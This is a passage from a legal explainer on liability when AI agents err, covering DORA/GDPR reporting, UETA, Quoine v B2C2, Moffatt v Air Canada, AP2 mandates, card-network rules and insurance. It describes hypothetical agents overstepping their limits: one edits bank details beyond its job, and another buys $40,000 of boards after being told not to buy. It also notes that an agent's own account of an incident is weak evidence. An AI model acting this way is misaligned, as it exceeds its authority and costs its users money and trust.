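Applying the GDPR's high-risk test requires judgement. Some of the 140 customers may have missed a rent payment, and strangers may have learned who was expecting money. The other 8,860 had a wrong number on file for a few hours and lost nothing, so the firm might reasonably treat the two groups differently. DORA will require it to contact the 140 anyway, because the incident affected their money.

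Small changes in the facts could have changed whether the firm had to report. If the agent had corrupted 3,000 records and the firm had stopped payouts for only 90 minutes, the incident might have met only the data threshold, and DORA would then have required no report. If an engineer had restored the numbers at 09:10, before any payout, the firm could probably have handled the incident entirely in its internal records, which both laws would still have required.

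Under the Council's proposal, the firm would have to notify the Data Protection Commission only if it judged that a high risk was likely, and it would have until 10:30 on Saturday to do so. DORA's reporting duty would remain.

The change might also reveal an earlier breach of duty, which reporting the change would not remedy. The Central Bank could examine whether the firm had tested the agent before connecting it to production, who had approved the connection, and why the agent had permission to edit bank details for a job involving telephone numbers. If the answers were poor, the firm would already have been in breach on Monday, before any account number was wrong.

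DORA requires the final report to identify the root cause. The agent's own explanation would be weak evidence, for the same reasons as in the Replit and PocketOS cases. The firm would need the tool calls, the instructions the agent had received and a copy of the table from before 09:00. If it had only an audit log showing that an authorised account had updated 9,000 rows, it could describe the damage accurately but not explain what caused it.

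## Who bears the loss?

When an agent makes an unwanted purchase, the company using it will usually bear most of the loss. The seller can normally enforce the contract, the bank can normally treat the payment as authorised, and the agent's supplier has usually limited its liability. Most of the rules behind this result are older than today's agents, and it is unclear how far courts will adapt them to software that chooses its own actions.

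Suppose the furniture retailer has a branch in the United States. An employee there asks the agent to recommend a supplier of oak boards, but not to buy any. The agent orders $40,000 worth from a sawmill, which cuts them to the retailer's sizes and won't take them back. The retailer has no use for the boards and resells them for $25,000, so somebody has to bear a loss of $15,000.

| Party | Likely share of the $15,000 | What could change it |
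|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Most or all of it | A successful claim against one of the others |
| Sawmill | Nothing | It had reason to know the order was a mistake |
| Agent's supplier | Nothing, or an amount up to its liability limit | A contract with a higher limit |
| Insurer | Nothing under most ordinary policies | A policy that covers mistakes by AI |

### Is the order binding?

The main US law on this question is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that each state can adopt. Every state except New York has done so, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act covers "electronic agents", which include any program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing it. Both a language model with a purchasing tool and a simple script that reorders screws fit this description.

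Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which, according to the comments published with the Act, includes the acts of the person's electronic agent. The comments treat the program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

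This favours the sawmill, because a tool has no authority of its own to exceed, so the order looks like the retailer's own act. If a human buyer had ignored the instruction, the retailer could have argued that the buyer had no authority to place the order. The sawmill would then have had to show that the retailer had made the buyer appear authorised.

The retailer's best reply is that the Act was written for simpler programs. The Act's comments assume software that works within preset limits. They say courts may interpret the definition differently if programs learn to act autonomously, but not what that interpretation should be. A court might also think that a company that chooses a less predictable tool should bear more of the risk.

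Section 10 deals with errors, and has three rules:

- If the two sides agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that side can cancel a transaction containing an error that the other would have caught by following it too.
- An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can cancel if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it.
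- In all other cases, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

The second rule would protect a customer who typed "10 chairs" instead of "1" to the retailer's sales agent and never saw a confirmation screen. It doesn't protect the retailer from its own agent's mistakes, because it covers only mistakes by people. It is also doubtful that section 10 applies to the oak order, because the section concerns changes and errors in records sent between the parties, and the sawmill received exactly the order that the agent sent.

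The remaining option is the ordinary law of mistake. A company can generally escape a contract because of its own mistake only if it hadn't taken on the risk of that mistake, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A furniture company's order for $40,000 worth of oak looks normal. An order for 80,000 screws from a retailer that had always bought 400 would be more suspicious, so the retailer would have a better case.

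### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading judgment on mistaken trades between computers is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept the market supplied with prices. B2C2 traded there using its own software.

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. Quoine's usual orders disappeared.
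2. B2C2's programmer had given its software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when the market supplied too little information. The real price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
3. On 19 April Quoine's system decided that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was now B2C2's fallback price.

In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

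B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the two customers would never knowingly have paid such a price, and that B2C2 must have realised this. But nobody on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority examined what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. The majority found that he neither knew nor should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and that he did not set it to take advantage of such a buyer.

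One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. According to the Singapore Law Review's summary of his dissent, a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong. This test would cover many more machine errors, because it would not depend on what the other side's programmer had foreseen. It would also make automated trades less certain, since either party could ask a court to review a surprising price afterwards.

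The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. It did not decide what happens when a program can respond differently to the same input on another day. It also left open how much B2C2 should receive and whether bitcoin can be held on trust. The judgment doesn't bind American courts.

The retailer made the mistake in the oak board order, so a court would consider what the sawmill knew. If the sawmill takes orders through a conventional web shop, the court could apply the majority's test fairly easily, and the retailer would probably lose. The test is harder to apply if the sawmill sells through a language model that negotiates each order, because no programmer chose the model's replies. The court might then have to consider what the people running the model had learned about customers' mistakes.

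### A chatbot's promise

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a smaller and simpler problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

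Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

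The decision concerns negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal didn't decide whether a chatbot can change the terms of a contract. Air Canada's defence based on its own contract terms failed because the airline never supplied a copy of them. The airline also gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether a language model should be treated differently from a scripted chatbot. The chatbot took no action in any system. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

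*Moffatt* would matter more to the retailer if the sawmill's chatbot had wrongly told customers they could return cut boards. An employee who read that statement and relied on it would have a claim much like Moffatt's. If only the retailer's AI agent had read it, the retailer would have to persuade a court that a program's reliance counts as the retailer's own.

### Unauthorised or merely mistaken

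The retailer might try to recover the money from its bank instead. Whether it can depends on whether the payment was unauthorised, meaning that someone with no right to use the account made it, such as a thief with a stolen password. If someone with permission pays too much or buys the wrong thing, the law usually treats the payment as authorised but mistaken. An agent that exceeds its instructions looks more like the second case, because its user gave it access.

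| Payment in the US | Who usually pays for a thief's payment | Who usually pays when the user's agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | The bank, if the consumer reports it promptly | The consumer |
| With a consumer's credit card | The card company or the seller | The seller if the consumer's dispute succeeds, otherwise the consumer |
| From a business bank account | Often the business, if the bank followed the agreed checks | The business |

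According to the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of a federal regulation, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker access to a bank account is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the consumer has already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

An AI agent isn't a "person" under this regulation, because the term covers only people and organisations, but that probably doesn't help the consumer. If the agent is a tool, the consumer made the payment, and if the agent's supplier counts as the person with access, the consumer gave the supplier that access. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* likewise concludes that someone who hands over their login details is responsible for what follows, whether a human or an AI uses them.

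Consumers can reverse a purchase more easily if they paid by credit card. They can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the seller usually bears the loss if the dispute succeeds. Mondaq warns that some customers will dispute charges simply because they dislike what the agent chose. A seller with too many successful disputes may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Large sellers can shift this risk to the agent's supplier by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

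The retailer's transfer to the sawmill comes under the rules for businesses, which are harsher. The Arizona Legislature's *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders* is substantially the same as the version in every other state. It treats a payment as the customer's "whether or not authorized" if the bank and customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith. The agent logged in correctly, so the bank owes the retailer nothing.

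But the same law requires the bank to follow the customer's written instructions restricting payments, as long as they arrive in time and don't conflict with the customer's agreement with the bank. The retailer could have told its bank to reject any transfer above $5,000 without a second employee's approval. If the bank had then accepted a $40,000 transfer from the agent alone, it could not have relied on this rule. The employee's instruction to the agent not to buy did not protect the retailer this way, because the bank never received it.

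### Proving what the user asked for

Even when the rules would favour the user, the evidence may not be good enough. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August), gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop can show an order from the user's account, the agent's supplier can show the instruction, and the payment company can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to that instruction.

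This happens because the shop checks only the agent's access token. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier for shopping in general, and it still works on the day the user says not to buy. Luitel proposes giving each task its own reference number, which would appear in every company's records along with signed limits. The shop would have to check those limits before taking payment.

Google's payment protocol, AP2, has some of these features. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away:

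1. The agent restates the task, including limits such as a maximum price. The user approves and signs this "open mandate" on a screen that no language model controls.
2. The agent finds an offer, and the seller signs a description of exactly what it is selling.
3. The agent signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase and sends it to the seller with the user's open mandate.
4. Conventional software at the seller checks the purchase against the user's limits. The payment companies check a separate mandate for the money.
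5. The seller and the payment companies issue signed receipts, so that each payment is linked to one purchase.

If the sawmill had used AP2, it would have had to reject the oak order, because the employee had never signed a mandate to buy anything. But an agent with a login to the sawmill's ordinary web shop could have placed the same order without the protocol.

AP2 also records what the user approved, which may differ from what the user first asked for. The agent writes the mandate, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. If the employee had approved "buy oak boards, maximum $40,000" after only a glance, the signed mandate would have been strong evidence against the retailer. Luitel proposes that the agent's supplier also keep the original request, so that an investigator could compare it with the mandate.

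Another rule forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate until it receives a rejection of its previous attempt. This should prevent duplicate purchases after a lost reply, but it depends on the agent's own software following the rule. The specification doesn't cover how companies should settle disputes, how long they must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them. It also doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its task to another agent.

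Card companies are adding their own requirements. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for payments by AI agents on 18 April. According to Mondaq, Visa requires suppliers of these agents to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. Following these rules can protect a supplier from Visa's penalties, but not from a claim by its own customer.

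Banks don't yet have a common approach to purchases by AI agents. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents that use customers' card details, while agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Agents still make few such purchases.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the government's standards agency, to find or develop ways to verify an agent's authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect all the companies involved. NIST's own draft plan starts with agents working inside a single organisation, where this problem is easiest to solve.

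### American Express offers to pay

American Express has gone further than recording the instruction. It has promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's error, which would move some losses from users and sellers to the card company. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* set several conditions:

- The company must have issued the card in the US, and the agent must be registered with it.
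- The agent must have sent American Express a purchase instruction that the cardholder approved.
- The purchase must differ from that instruction.
- The cardholder must first try to return the goods, where possible.

The protection covers the full price and other reasonable charges, but it may not apply to requests that use vague terms such as "best" or "really nice". A request for "the best oak boards" might therefore not be protected, whereas "oak boards, 25 mm thick, under $3,000" would give the company specific requirements to check.

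These terms fit a purchase of the wrong boards better than the retailer's case. An employee who told the agent not to buy anything would not have approved a purchase instruction, so the agent would have had none to send. The protection might therefore not cover the most obvious kind of overreach, which is buying something after being told not to. The company might still accept such a claim through its ordinary disputes process.

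American Express told Musat (2026, *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*) that it would also protect sellers from payment reversals when the agent caused the error within an approved transaction. If an attacker had taken over the agent, the company would treat the purchase as fraud.

The promise applies only "in the future", and its full conditions have not yet been published. American Express published its method for recording instructions in October, but no company was using it for live purchases, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

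### Claims against the agent's supplier

The retailer could also claim that the agent's supplier sold it a product that ignores instructions. According to Mondaq, this is the least settled part of the law, because the payment rules divide losses between customers and banks but not between customers and the firms that supply agents. The outcome will depend on the contract, what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request, and what records survive.

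Many disputes will concern conditions nobody stated. In Mondaq's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, and the supplier could reply that the traveller never set a minimum connection time. The retailer has a stronger case, because the instruction "do not buy" leaves little to interpret.

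Even if the retailer wins the argument, it may not recover much. Business software contracts usually exclude lost profits and limit the supplier's total liability, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic set the limit this way in 2025. If the retailer pays $500 a month for its agent, the limit is $6,000, and the retailer would still bear the remaining $9,000 of its loss and probably some legal costs. A limit based on fees also does not depend on what an agent can do, so the user of a cheap agent with access to a large bank account bears most of the risk.

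The supplier may hold the only full log of the run. Wagner and Mushahwar, in *Who Said 'Buy'?*, suggest that companies check whether their contracts give them access to the agent's logs and records of instructions. They also recommend settling in advance who is responsible when an agent acts outside its instructions. A large customer may be able to negotiate both points, along with a higher liability limit.

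### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products newly placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can presume some of this if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

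Only individuals can claim under the Directive. They can recover losses from death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The Directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It would not have helped the retailer in Europe either, because the retailer is a company and lost only money. A company whose agent wiped its customer database couldn't claim under the Directive for the lost records.

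A person whose home agent deleted their family photographs might have a claim if there was no other copy. If a free backup existed, there might be no loss to compensate. Agents on the market before 9 December remain under the older rules, but a substantial later change can make software count as a new product. Suppliers update agents so often that courts may soon have to decide which updates are substantial.

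### What insurance covers

The oak order fits poorly into the usual kinds of business insurance. General liability insurance mainly pays when a company injures other people or damages their property, and the boards caused no injury or damage. Crime insurance requires theft or fraud. Cyber insurance often requires an attack or a system failure, but every system worked and the agent used a valid login. Professional liability insurance covers customers' claims about poor service, and no customer has complained. A broadly worded policy could still cover some of the loss.

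Insurers have also begun to explicitly exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions matter most when an AI system's output contributes to an injury, property damage or a claim such as defamation. They make little difference to the retailer, because its general liability policy would probably not have paid for unwanted boards even without them.

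Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This is closer to the retailer's problem, but the retailer has lost its own money and nobody is suing it over the agent's performance. It could also be hard to show that the agent performed worse than expected. If the agent had always placed one unwanted order in every 10,000, another one might not count.
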